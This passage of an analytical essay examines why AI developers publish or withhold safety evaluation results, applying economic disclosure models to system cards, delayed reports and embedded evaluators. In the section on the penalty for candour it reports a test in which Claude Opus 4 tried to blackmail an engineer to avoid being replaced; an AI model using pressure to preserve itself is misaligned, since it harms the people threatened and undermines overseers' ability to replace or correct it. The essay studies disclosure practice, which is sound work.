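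A better study would start with the decision. Reuel and colleagues' interview guide asks people what they are trying to decide when they look at evaluation results, what information is usually missing, and whether they ever need to evaluate the evaluation itself. Asking buyers to describe the last time a safety result changed their choice of model would reveal more, because people may say that safety matters to them and then choose on price.

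Milgrom's model has a second possible outcome, in which buyers ignore every report and the salesman therefore says nothing useful. He dismisses it as unnatural because a buyer would have no reason to ignore precise information that takes no effort to read. But a 210-page system card takes days to read, so a small company may reasonably ignore it. If most customers do, developers will gain few sales by publishing a good one, and will publish mainly for regulators, researchers and journalists.

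Reactions to real launches provide only anecdotal evidence. The British lawmakers' letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro and an Anthropic researcher's criticism of the Grok 4 launch show that some attentive people cared. But the lawmakers had joined a campaign and the researcher worked for a competitor, so neither is good evidence of what ordinary customers thought. A fall in sales after a launch would also be hard to interpret, since customers might have left because of price, performance or, in Grok's case, antisemitic posts.

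### The penalty for candour

Publishing a bad result can reduce trust in a developer more than silence would. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4, in a fictional test scenario, had tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. The finding led to hostile headlines. Other developers might not have run such a test or published the result, but a reader who saw only the headlines could easily have concluded that Opus 4 was more dangerous than competing models.

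Disclosing a dangerous capability can also look like advertising. When Anthropic described the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, some people suspected the company of seeking publicity. The suspicion is understandable, because a finding that a model is very good at breaking into software is bad news for the public but attractive to a security company that wants to buy the model. The theory of unravelling assumes that everyone agrees on which results are favourable, but people disagree about results that show dangerous capabilities.

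Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer that may fit this situation better. In it, very good news can lead someone else to take an action that harms the firm, and in some outcomes the firm discloses only moderate results. An AI developer might similarly publish a capability score high enough to impress customers but withhold one high enough to alarm a regulator. A developer that withholds a score could then have either a weak model or an extremely strong one.

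More detailed disclosure also gives critics more to find. Simula's researchers could criticise how Anthropic presented the regressions in Mythos 5 only because Anthropic had disclosed them. The criticism may be right, but a developer that looks only at how each disclosure hurts it might disclose less next time.

It is hard to tell whether that has happened. Anthropic still disclosed unflattering results in its September 2026 card after the headlines about Opus 4, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6.2. But these companies may be exceptions, and a developer that withheld such results because of the headlines would leave no public trace.

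Firms in other industries also disclose more bad news than the simple models predict. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, which found that voluntary-disclosure models can't explain how often managers issue forecasts of bad news. He suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold news. Both motives are plausible for AI developers. A company that admits to a regression makes its good results more believable, and one that makes a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk can face a penalty in California.

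Readers can reduce the penalty for disclosing problems by comparing disclosures fairly. If one developer reports a failure in 5 per cent of runs and another reports nothing, the first has given evidence that it looked for a problem and found one. The second developer's failure rate could be zero, 5 or 50 per cent, so treating the first as less safe on this evidence alone rewards the second for publishing less.

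### Why developers withhold results

A full description of how a model failed a biology test could help someone repeat the failure on purpose, which is why the Frontier Model Forum wants companies to keep specific vulnerabilities private. This risk justifies leaving out prompts, methods and some scores, but rarely the conclusion. For example, OpenAI can disclose that GPT-6.2 reached its High threshold in biology without explaining how to make a pathogen.

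Smith explains that the effect of a disclosure on competitors depends on the kind of news. A firm with lower costs may discourage its competitors by revealing them, so it has good reason to do so. News that the whole market is growing encourages competitors to expand, so the firm may prefer to withhold it. The details Anthropic redacted about what had made its research faster are the second kind, because competitors could copy the methods. Refusal rates and jailbreak scores reveal much less about how to build a model, so trade secrecy is a weak excuse for omitting them.

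Developers are also in a hurry, because a company that waits to finish a long report may lose customers to a competitor that launches first. This excuse weakens with time. Suppose again that 20 per cent of models are worrying, and that 60 per cent of clean models and 50 per cent of worrying ones have reports on launch day. A model without a report then has a 24 per cent chance of being worrying. If the shares three months later are 95 and 50 per cent, the chance for a model that still has no report is 71 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why a delay of a few days deserves more patience than one of several months. They also show why a legal deadline helps. When every large developer must publish at launch, being busy no longer explains a missing report on the first day.

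A company may also fear losing control of what outsiders publish about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses how much evaluators who work inside a developer should disclose. If these evaluators publish nothing, companies may be more willing to let them in, but the public can't judge the review and puts no pressure on the company to fix what it found. Disclosing that a review took place, but not its findings, is a small improvement. In Dye's terms, it removes the doubt about whether a result exists, so people who know about the review can infer something from continued silence about its findings.

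*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also considers standard ratings, which could let readers compare developers without seeing sensitive details if the reviews were similar enough in scope and method. For fuller reports, the developer could have a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators kept editorial control. The developer could still protect a dangerous detail or a trade secret, but it couldn't veto an embarrassing conclusion. METR had a weaker arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.
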